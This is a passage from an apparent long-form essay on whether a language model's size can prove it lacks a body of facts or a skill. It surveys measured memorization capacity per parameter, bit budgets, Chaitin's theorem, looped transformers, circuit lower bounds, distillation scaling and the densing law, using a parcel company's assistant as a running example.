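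A side experiment by Basareh and colleagues makes it less likely that this result is due to the large embedding tables in these networks. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied how many names and relations the facts involved. With 9,216 names and one relation, the smallest successful network was 6 numbers wide and stored about 2.2 bits per parameter. With 96 names and 96 relations, it was 45 numbers wide and had most of its parameters outside the embedding table, but it stored a similar amount, about 1.8 bits per parameter.

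A stricter standard for success probably explains much of the remaining difference. Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest network that got every fact right, whereas Morris and colleagues gave their networks more data than they could store and counted partial storage. Measurements by Tan, Du and Feng (2026) in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* show how much this matters. They applied the random-string method to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model while its own weights stay frozen. LoRA is the most common kind. One adapter with 550,000 parameters stored 98% of the information in 800 strings (about 1.0 bits per parameter), 93% in 1,600 strings (about 1.9) and 54% in 3,200 strings (about 2.2). The number of bits per parameter was highest when the adapter failed to store nearly half of the information.

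None of these experiments changes one cause at a time on the same network, so nobody can yet say how much each cause contributes. The biography figure is the closer match for judging whether a wrapper could answer customers' questions from memory. The string figure suits cases like the secret random codes that the parcel company might add to its table, particularly if an attacker needed only part of each code.

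### Readings that turn on a detail of the set-up

Tan and colleagues first checked their method by training all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. After 256,000 training steps, they measured 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the figure from Morris and colleagues for 32-bit precision. After 16,000 steps, they had measured only 3.04 for the same model, and the LoRA adapters' readings at that stage were 14 to 34% below their later ones. Every reading was still rising when training stopped, by 2 to 7% for each doubling of the steps.

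The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, and their size alone did not determine where in that range they fell. Three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each reached 2.03, 2.99 and 3.06, depending on which layers of the frozen model they modified. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter attached to the attention layers stored 0.53 bits per parameter at one learning rate and nothing at all at another. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

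An adapter with about 197,000 parameters stored 0.71 bits per parameter on a frozen network with random weights, and 2.80 on a network that had already learned English text. Tan and colleagues traced the low figure to the random network's output layer, which was so weak that no token could receive a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter had learned. They added one trainable parameter that multiplied the network's outputs, and the adapter's measured capacity rose more than fourfold, to 3.23 bits per parameter, so it did not need a trained network to store that much.

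*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a family of small transformers trained on random labels and also found a low value, 0.78 bits per parameter, which is less than a quarter of the figure Morris and colleagues reported. Researchers now commonly use the biography test to evaluate new model designs, including the looped models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which apply the same layers several times.

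Tuning can even change how capacity appears to grow. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew roughly as the number of facts to the power of 1.5. When they also tuned settings such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, it grew only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. Extrapolating from the first set of runs to a large number of facts would therefore greatly overestimate the network size required.

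### Reading a model's size from what it knows

If storage per parameter were constant, anyone could work out a model's size from the number of obscure facts it gets right, even if its developer keeps the size secret. A test released in 2026 uses 1,400 questions for this purpose, in seven tiers that range from common knowledge to facts that hardly any model gets right. The test's developer fitted a line to the scores and known sizes of openly available models, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.

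Two other researchers reran the code and found two serious problems. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrongly answered, many of them about academics who share a name with somebody else. They also found that the code raised negative tier totals to zero, whereas the scoring method in the paper deducted a point for each wrong answer and allowed totals below zero. Small models guess often, so this change raised their scores and flattened the line, which made the size estimates for strong models much larger. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from roughly 260 billion to 8.3 trillion. The researchers warned against treating 1.5 trillion as the model's real size and took the change as a sign that the estimates were unreliable.

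The developer largely agreed, called the release premature, and listed estimates from twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. A revised version of the test no longer deducts points for wrong answers, leaves out 89 doubtful questions and uses 93 open models as its reference. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in those models' scores, but the 90% interval for a single model still extends about threefold in either direction. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

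Refusals make a model look smaller than it is, because the test scores them as ignorance. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Trying to show that a wrapper lacks some body of facts by asking about them is subject to the same error, since a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance.

Among open models of the same size released between 2023 and 2026, recall of rare facts has not measurably improved, a finding that held up through both the audit and the revision. The revised estimate is a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain would have been about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had followed the trend that other researchers have claimed for capability per parameter in general. Better training recipes have therefore done little to increase the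 number of rare facts that ordinary models hold per parameter.

That makes the measured capacities more useful as forecasts, since the next model trained in the usual way will probably resemble the last one. It is weak evidence of the most a network could store, because developers of general-purpose models have little reason to fill the weights with facts like the founding years of minor museums. A company with a slow database, however, could have good reason to train a network to memorize its table.

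### The gap between measured capacity and the bit budget

Allen-Zhu and Li write that language models "can and only can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter". Their experiments strongly support the claim that models can store 2 bits per parameter, but they can't rule out 3, because training tries only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own figure. They write that training may miss the best setting, so they are "only ever measuring a lower bound on model capacity". Elsewhere in the paper they call their result a clear upper bound, which is true only of networks trained the way they trained theirs.

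A certificate needs an upper bound for every setting of the weights. The bit budget is the one available, and it lies well above anything these experiments reached:

| Measurement | Bits stored per parameter | Bits available per parameter | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| Same models rounded to 8 bits | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Same models rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4 | 18% |
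| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | 3.51 | 16 | 22% |
| Same designs at 32 bits | 3.83 | 32 | 12% |

The ceiling is thus four to eight times higher than the measured capacity. Lowering it much would require showing that a good part of the budget is unusable, and the redundancy from reordering neurons makes only a small part unusable. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives a different setting of the weights that computes the same function, so there are fewer functions than settings. For a layer of 4,096 neurons between two layers of 1,024, all the possible reorderings account for about 43,000 of the 134 million bits at 16-bit precision.

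Theory sets no limit below the full bit budget either. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato) constructs a transformer that memorises one label for each of N input sequences. The transformer is only 14 numbers wide but extremely deep, with a single attention layer. Like the networks that Vardi and colleagues built, it has about √N parameters of about √N bits each. That totals roughly N bits, which is close to the minimum needed to store N yes-or-no labels. Carefully chosen weights can therefore use nearly the whole budget, ignoring factors that grow with the logarithm of N.

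Those ignored factors matter here. For 3 billion labels, log2 N is about 31, so one such factor would exceed the gap between measured capacity and the bit budget. The construction also relies on very long weights, whereas a real model has many short ones, and it doesn't show how to train such a network. The theorem does establish that transformers as a class are not inherently limited to using a fixed small fraction of their bits, at least when the designer can choose the depth and precision. It remains an open question whether a standard 16-bit model could store 5 bits per parameter, or 12.

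Whether the billion-parameter wrapper could hold the table of 100 million people, which takes 3.1 billion bits, depends on which figure is used. At the biography figure of 2 bits per parameter, it would hold 2 billion bits, about two thirds of the table. At the string figure of 3.51 bits per parameter, it would hold the whole table with a little to spare. These figures suggest that the wrapper runs out of room at about 64 million and 112 million people, respectively. But its bit budget is 16 billion, which rules out perfect recall only for tables of more than about 513 million people. A developer whose table has between 64 million and 513 million people may well be right that the wrapper depends on its database, but the wrapper's size does not prove it.

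The parcel company could lose its certificate this way if it upgraded to a billion parameters to make the assistant more fluent. Based on both measured figures, ordinary training would still leave out a large part of the company's 5-billion-bit table. But the new budget has room for the table three times over, so it can no longer rule out that the model has stored the whole table.

Lowering a model's precision lowers the ceiling on how much it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost no facts when they went from 16 bits to 8, so that step halves the ceiling with no apparent loss of stored knowledge. That reduction isn't enough to certify that the billion-parameter wrapper lacks the table of 100 million people, and neither is 4-bit precision, which leaves a budget of 4 billion bits. At 3 bits per parameter, the budget of 3 billion bits would rule out perfect recall, but not getting 95% of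 each attribute right, which takes about 2.85 billion. At 2 bits, it would rule out both. Morris and colleagues mention work in which models kept much of their usefulness at even lower precision, so such a wrapper might still do its job. The certificate would then depend on nobody retraining the model at 16 bits.

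## Why the proof for facts does not carry over to skills

The counting proof works because a database could contain any of an enormous number of tables, and the weights need enough bits to distinguish between them. Multiplication has only one correct table. The logarithm of one is zero, so the same proof gives a lower bound of zero bits for multiplication.

### The length of the shortest program

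A skill therefore needs a different measure of size. The size of a skill is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a given distribution of tasks. For example, the tasks could be the route requests that dispatchers send in a typical month, and the score could be coming within 1% of the cheapest route for 95% of them. The size depends on the distribution as well as the score. If dispatchers only ever ask for the same dozen routes, a list of a dozen answers is enough, and the skill is no bigger than that list.

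This definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. Switching to a different machine changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program for one machine will run on another with an interpreter added. For a neural network, the code that runs the network serves as the machine and the weights as the program. The fixed number may be large here, because ordinary programs are awkward to write as weights.

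A table of the products of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits has 10^20 entries of up to 20 digits each. Storing it would take about 6.6 × 10^21 bits, roughly four trillion times the budget of the parcel company's 100-million-parameter wrapper, but the schoolbook method that generates every entry fits in a few hundred bytes.

Counting does prove that the wrapper lacks most possible skills, if a skill is any function that answers yes or no to each 31-bit input. There are 2^31 such inputs, and so 2^(2.1 billion) such functions. The wrapper has at most 2^(1.6 billion) settings, so it can compute only a vanishing fraction of them. But nearly all possible functions of this kind are patternless and would be useless as tools, and the proof doesn't identify any useful function that the wrapper cannot compute.

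The company already owns a route planner, and the length of that program is an upper limit on the size of the route-planning skill. The second premise of the argument from size is therefore in tension with the fourth. People can check a planner of a few hundred lines because it is short, but its shortness is also evidence that the skill would fit in the weights. A database does not have this problem because people can read it one row at a time, however long it is.

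### Chaitin's limit on proofs of size

Some tools are much longer than the planner. A chess program might include a hundred megabytes of learned data for judging positions, and perhaps nobody knows of a shorter program that plays equally well. A proof that none exists would be useful.

In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that proofs of this kind work only up to a small number of bits. For any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, there is a number L such that the system can't prove of any particular object that it needs more than L bits, even though all but finitely many objects do. The proof takes four steps.

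1. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in the system, from the shortest up, until it finds one that concludes "x needs more than L bits" for some particular x. The program then prints x and stops.
2. The program has to contain the rules of the system, which take some fixed number of bits, c, and the number L, which takes about log2 L bits.
3. If the program ever finds such a proof, it prints x, so x needs only about c + log2 L bits.
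4. Once L is larger than c + log2 L, this contradicts the proof that the program found. A system that proves only true statements therefore contains no such proof.

The argument resembles the Berry paradox but is rigorous. In the paradox, the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" seems to define that integer, yet the phrase has only fifty-seven letters.

Because log2 L grows slowly, the threshold is barely higher than c. If the search program takes 10,000 bits, the threshold is only a few dozen bits above that. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) estimates the threshold for a closely related theorem at around 1,000 bits. The wrapper's budget of 1.6 billion bits is far above both figures.

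The theorem covers skills as well as objects. Suppose the search program looks for a tool and a proof that nothing under L bits can match the tool's score, and runs the tool once it finds both. The search program then has the same skill in about c + log2 L bits, which again contradicts the proof.

This obstacle also applies to tables of facts. The certificate for the parcel company's secret codes avoided it by relying on the codes being drawn at random, which gives near certainty but no proof about the particular codes drawn. Nobody draws a planner at random, so no equivalent method is available for skills.

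A certificate for a real network is still possible, because Chaitin's theorem concerns programs with no limit on running time, and a network's running time can be limited. A network does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a cap on the number of tokens limits the total. A computer can then test every setting of the weights on a finite set of tasks, and if none reaches a given score, the search proves that none can. With 30 bits of weights there are about a billion settings, and testing a thousand per second takes about 12 days.

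With 50 bits, the same search takes about 36,000 years. For the wrapper, the number of settings has about 480 million digits. So the obstacle for real networks is computing time, and a usable certificate requires a mathematical method that covers all the settings at once.

### What general prediction requires

Legg found such a shortcut for one very broad ability. He considered predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence an n-bit program can generate must be at least about n bits long.

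For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor much shorter than n bits therefore fails on some sequence that an n-bit program can generate.

This bound applies to the sequences as a set and implies little about any one of them. A predictor only a few lines long can learn to continue any repeating string, however long and patternless the repeated part, because that part appears in the input. Similarly, a wrapper that receives the road map in its input doesn't have to store it.

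Legg also describes a single small predictor that learns every sequence some program can generate in at most 2^n steps for the first n digits. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit from the first one whose output matches the digits so far. The only sequences that require a large predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, so no dispatcher will ever need one.

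The small predictor is too slow to use, since after 60 digits it has to run about 2^61 programs for 2^61 steps each. Legg notes that a version of his lower bound still holds when the measure of complexity includes running time, so a predictor that is both small and fast must fail on some sequence that is almost as easy to generate. But that sequence is constructed specifically to make that predictor fail, and route planning is not.

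### Computation in place of size

Chess programs trade time for size on a more practical scale. The Top Chess Engine Championship runs a side event for programs of at most 4,096 bytes, and Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports that the entrants play above grandmaster level. Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* gives the winner of the fourth edition, Ice4, a rating of 3041. These ratings come from games between programs, so they don't translate exactly to the human scale.

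A program of 4,096 bytes has 32,768 bits, the same as 2,048 16-bit parameters. The wrapper's budget is nearly 50,000 times larger. These programs hold very little chess knowledge. They search possible moves and replies several moves ahead, score the resulting positions with a simple formula, and pick the move with the best outcome against good replies. A language model that has to answer in one pass can't search like this, and the networks researchers have trained to imitate a chess engine without searching are far larger than four kilobytes.

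The byte count also depends on the software already on the machine. The competition version of another entrant, 4ku, is compressed source code that the launch script compiles just before play (*chess engine for android 4ku 20*, 2023). The compiler is much larger than 4,096 bytes but does not count toward the limit.

A program with a high average score can still have strange gaps in its skill. The TalkChess forum thread *4ku 3.0* (2023) puts version 2.0 of the chess program 4ku at 2692 on a standard rating list, and version 3.0 about 167 points higher in games against its predecessor. Yet in one game of the final against Ice4, version 3.0 had a king, queen and rook against a bare king, gave away the rook, and drew the game. A tester who tried only endings like this one would have badly underestimated the program.

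Looped language models make a similar trade inside a network. An ordinary transformer passes its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped model sends the result through the same stack several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* compared the two designs on the biography test, using models with 1 million to 40 million parameters. Both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not increase storage capacity.

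On arithmetic it did a great deal. The models had to work out nested expressions, using whole numbers that wrap around at 23, and give the answer without writing any intermediate steps. For the longest expressions, with 24 operations, the results were:

| Layers with their own weights | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 92.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 20.0% |
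| 6 | 2 | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 34.8% |

In the last row, the network with 12 separate layers scored only 35% after training. But it can do anything that a looped pair of layers does in six passes, because its weights could contain six copies of the pair. Some settings of its weights would therefore score 78%, and others 92%. Treating 35% as the network's limit would greatly underestimate what it can do, and the error would come from too many parameters rather than too few.

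*CHASE* (2026) ran the same arithmetic task on Mamba, which is not a transformer, and looped models again beat unlooped ones with the same number of parameters. Among looped models that used the same total computation, those with the fewest separate layers scored best. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found that looping mainly helped mathematical reasoning, while adding a memory bank helped recover performance on common-sense questions.

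*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that, at a larger scale, looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Differences in training data may explain part of this result. Extra passes helped much more in subjects that need reasoning than in those that need knowledge.

The same paper includes a theorem about a task close to the planner's. A single-layer transformer can determine whether any point on a map is reachable from any other if it loops through its layer enough times. The number of passes needed is proportional to the logarithm of the longest shortest path between any two points. Part of the map may be stored in the weights and the rest given in the input. The layer has to be twice as wide as the number of points, so its size grows with the map, but longer routes require only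 more passes. The proof relies on a simplified transformer and covers only whether a route exists, not which one is cheapest.

So a bit budget alone is little use even as a rough guide to whether a model has a skill. The parcel company could retrain its wrapper to loop six times, and the wrapper could gain a good deal of reasoning ability while B stayed the same.

### What complexity theory proves about circuits and transformers

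Complexity theorists try to prove that particular tasks need a certain amount of computation, so their field is the natural place to look for a shortcut. They usually model a network as a circuit, in which simple gates combine a few bits at a time and pass on the results. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) argues that circuits suit transformers because a transformer also computes in parallel and in a fixed number of steps.

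Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates, that circuits in a class called TC0 can reproduce one pass of a transformer if its depth is fixed and its precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC0 circuits have a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. A transformer that meets these depth and precision conditions therefore cannot perform any task outside TC0 in one pass. This is mainly a limit on serial computation, which is a separate ground for ruling out a capability, and it is hard to apply to a given task. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), for example, studied how mastery of basic concepts spreads through a deep tree of prerequisites, and left open whether TC0 circuits can compute it.

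Chen, Peng and Wu came closer to a bound on size in 2025. They found a function that a transformer of fixed depth can compute only if its layers are very wide. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (February 2026) called this the only lower bound for multi-layer transformers that rests on no unproved assumption. The bound covers only decoder-only models, in which each token depends on earlier ones alone, but most current language models are of this type. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (August 2026) extended it to a more general function. Theorists chose these functions because they could prove something about them. The theorems describe how width must grow with input length, but they don't give a minimum number of parameters for planning routes.

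Much stronger results about circuits came in late 2026. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is a sum like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Anthropic's version shows that a circuit of additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, for some constant c > 0. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. In August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson had picked out a bound of just n² log log n as the most exciting in a batch of new results.

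Networks also round and compare numbers, so a bound on additions and multiplications doesn't cover everything a network does. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that ordinary Boolean circuits, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, could be much more powerful than algebraic circuits, and that the result does not carry over to them.

For Boolean circuits, the news came a day later in an OpenAI paper about matrix multiplication. Part of its argument implies that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes on the order of N(log N)^η gates for a list of N bits, where η is some number above zero. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to N, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness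 circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's theorem to Boolean circuits. For a list of 2^w items of 2w bits each, the circuit needs more than

N(w^η − 3) / 4

gates once w is large enough.

Nobody has found a value for η. If it were 0.1, the formula would stay below zero until the list had more than 2^59,049 items. A larger η would help, but the deeper limitation is that a bound on gates only weakly constrains the number of parameters. A transformer reuses its weights for every token, performing about two operations per parameter each time. On an input of 10,000 tokens, a network with 100 million parameters performs about two trillion operations. Those tokens contain perhaps 160,000 bits, so even if η were 1, the theorem would require fewer than 3 million gates.

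A gate count measures how much computation is done, and a short program can do a lot of computation. The same OpenAI paper shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes a minimum of about n^2.25 arithmetic operations as n grows, yet a program that multiplies them by the schoolbook method is only a few lines long. A lower bound on operations implies a lower bound on parameters only if something also limits how often the network can reuse each parameter.

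A certificate that rests on a conjecture instead of a proof loses its support if the conjecture is refuted, and this can happen even to widely believed conjectures. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in which a solver must satisfy many simple logical conditions at once, grows as 2^(cn) for some constant c, where n is the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

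Even a proof that P ≠ NP would be of little use here. Fast methods for finding the cheapest route have existed since the 1950s, so the planner's task is not one of the hard ones. For tasks that are hard, theorems of this type usually concern the worst case, while a wrapper only has to do well on the requests it gets. For example, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect chess on boards of arbitrary size takes exponential time, but Ice4 still plays strongly on the ordinary board.

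### Skills that depend on facts

A proof becomes possible again when a skill needs many independent facts. Suppose the parcel company prices a shipment by multiplying its weight by a fixed rate and adding a surcharge for the two depots involved. With 20,000 depots there are about 200 million pairs. Suppose each pair's surcharge is chosen independently and at random from 1,000 levels. One surcharge then takes 9.97 bits, and the whole table takes 1.99 billion bits.

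Subtracting the part of a correct quote that depends on weight gives the surcharge. A model that quotes correctly for every pair without the database must therefore contain the whole table, and the wrapper's 1.6 billion bits, or 8 bits per pair, are too few to hold it. With this budget, the earlier formula for partial recall shows that the wrapper must almost certainly get at least 14% of the pairs wrong.

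The rest of the skill adds almost nothing to its size. A program that reads the weight, multiplies and adds might take 10,000 bits, so the full skill takes between 1.99 billion bits and 10,000 bits more than that. The certificate covers only the surcharges, so if somebody puts the right surcharge in the prompt, the proof gives no reason to expect a wrong price.

A useful version of the skill may also need only a small fraction of the facts. If 2 million pairs account for 95% of shipments, their surcharges take 20 million bits, just over 1% of the budget. The wrapper could then price those shipments from memory.

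The independence of the surcharges matters even more. If the company calculates them from the distance between depots, a short formula and 20,000 pairs of coordinates can replace the table. At 40 bits per depot, the coordinates take 800,000 bits, while the table takes 1.99 billion.

The number of questions a model can answer is therefore a poor guide to how much it must store. In another experiment, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* used questions that chain three facts about invented people, phrased like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?". The answers to all of the about 800,000 possible questions followed from a set of individual relations. Looped models needed fewer example questions to learn to answer the rest.

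A very broad factual skill may require more facts than any model a developer would call small could hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. A billion-parameter wrapper has a thousandth of that. But the estimate is a projection from trained models, and many of Wikidata's entries follow from others. Chaitin's theorem also rules out any general proof that the database cannot be compressed much further than anyone has yet managed.

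## How small a model can be and still hold a skill

Nobody has a useful lower bound on the model size that most skills require, so a developer who wants to limit a capability by size has only one practical reference point, the smallest model known to have it. A parameter budget as large as that model's can hold the skill, but it is unknown whether a smaller one can. The reference point can only move down, as smaller models with the skill are found.

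### Networks that do the work of a program

Chess is a close parallel to the parcel company's planner. Stockfish, a chess program, searches a very large number of positions before it chooses a move. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used Stockfish to score every legal move in each position from 10 million games between people, which gave about 15 billion scores. It then trained transformers to predict those scores. In play, a trained transformer scores each legal move and picks the best, without searching the positions that might follow.

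Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 93.5% of a large set of chess puzzles. A network with 9 million parameters solved 85.5% and played nearly 300 rating points worse. The chess engine Stockfish, limited to a twentieth of a second per move, was still about 400 points ahead of the larger network. The smallest sufficient size therefore depends on the standard of play. Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) matched the earlier grandmaster-level networks with about 30 times less computation by better representing how the squares relate to each other.

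A change in training method let a small model multiply much longer numbers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it could not get beyond four-digit numbers. They then trained it to write out the intermediate steps and gradually removed those steps during training, until it wrote only the answer. The resulting model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. About 39 million of its parameters are an embedding table for some 50,000 tokens, and multiplication needs very few of those tokens. The remaining 85 million parameters would fit in the parcel company's 100-million-parameter wrapper.

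*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a two-layer transformer trained by the same method could learn to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly. With ordinary training, it got fewer than 1% right. Anyone who had tried only ordinary training would have greatly overestimated how large a model must be to hold this skill.

Small networks can also learn to plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on this game using only rewards, with no planning program and no example plans. The version later researchers have studied most closely has 1.29 million parameters and solves about 99% of the standard test levels. It solves more of the hard levels when given extra processing steps before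 its first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found a representation of the boxes' future routes inside such a network and changed its moves by editing that representation. This is good evidence that the network plans rather than just reacting to familiar positions.

The results closest to the planner's job come from mazes. In June 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters, found the shortest path in 74.5% of a set of hard 30-by-30 mazes. By October, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) had raised the score to 85% with a network of 7 million parameters. This network has only two layers, which it applies repeatedly to improve a draft answer. A variant with 5 million parameters solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

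Each of these puzzle networks does one narrow task, and none can hold a conversation. That narrowness is a weak reason to trust a size limit, because 7 million of a wrapper's 100 million parameters could be used for maze-solving, probably with little loss of fluency. A better reason to doubt that the wrapper could solve mazes is that it might not have enough steps to use those parameters in the same way. The maze network may run the equivalent of several hundred layers on one puzzle, whereas an ordinary small language model has perhaps a dozen or two for each token.

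### What distillation can compress

The chess networks are an example of distillation, with Stockfish as the teacher and the networks as the students. More often the teacher is a larger language model. Ordinary training on text shows the student only which token came next, but a teacher can give a probability for every possible next token, so the student also learns which alternatives were plausible.

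Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how far this goes. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using English web text, and fitted a formula to the results. In outline it is

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ.

L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's losses, or their average error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters in the student, excluding the embedding table, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the one the student would have reached without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%. It isn't exact, because it always adds something to the teacher's loss, and a few students had lower losses than their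 teachers.

More training data shrinks B / D^β towards zero but leaves A / N^α unchanged, so a student of fixed size has a minimum loss that more examples from the same teacher can't lower. A different teacher may lower it, but at best to the loss that ordinary training would reach with unlimited data. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and when the student's training stays below a threshold that rises with its size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does as well or better.

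A better teacher can also produce a worse student if the teacher is too far ahead for the student to imitate well. This is called the "capacity gap". The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, and the best teacher for a small student is weaker than the best one for a large student. A small model's failure to learn a skill from a very strong teacher is therefore poor evidence that the model is too small, because it might have learned the skill from a weaker teacher.

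The floor falls short of the lower bound required by the argument from size, for two reasons. It holds only for networks trained in one particular way, as do the measured capacities for facts. It also applies only to average error on web text, and a network that predicts web text very badly can still solve mazes.

The parcel company would find its planner unusually easy to distil. Unlike a language model, which takes a lot of compute and makes mistakes, the planner gives exact answers with almost no compute and can label as many invented road maps as the company likes. Because the answers are exact, distillation becomes ordinary training with practically unlimited data, so a shortage of examples would not keep the wrapper from learning to plan.

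### The densing law

The number of parameters needed to reach a given score has been falling quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly using each model's capability density, which is its "effective" size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model built to a fixed reference recipe would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

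The reference models have to be cheap enough to train in large numbers, and models that small score little better than chance on most benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues therefore worked in two stages:

1. They trained six sizes of model, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. From these they fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss on the benchmark answers from its size and the amount of training text.
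2. They used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, which predicts the benchmark score from that loss.

Running both curves backwards turns a score into an effective size, on the assumption that the reference model trains on a trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open models, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. In a curve fitted to the densest models of each period, density doubled about every 3.3 months. The November 2025 version covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

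Newer small models do get much higher scores. MiniCPM-1-2.4B roughly matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral's release, with about a third of the parameters. It is less clear how much of this trend reflects better use of each parameter. Xiao and colleagues credit much of it to larger and cleaner training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, both of which inflate scores.

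Benjamin and Lawrence, who audited the rare-fact test described earlier, call the law suspicious. They object that it rests on tiny in-house reference models and ignores obvious confounding factors, and they ask whether developers have simply used more and more computation on small models. The law also comes from the group that makes the MiniCPM models, which supplied the reference training data and some of the highest densities. The measurements could still be right, but an independent set of reference models would be reassuring.

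Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how accuracy depends on training computation rather than model size. Using about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the best accuracy developers could expect from a given amount of computation. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with errors below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. This supports the suspicion that much of the densing trend comes from training small models more heavily, though apparently not in mathematics.

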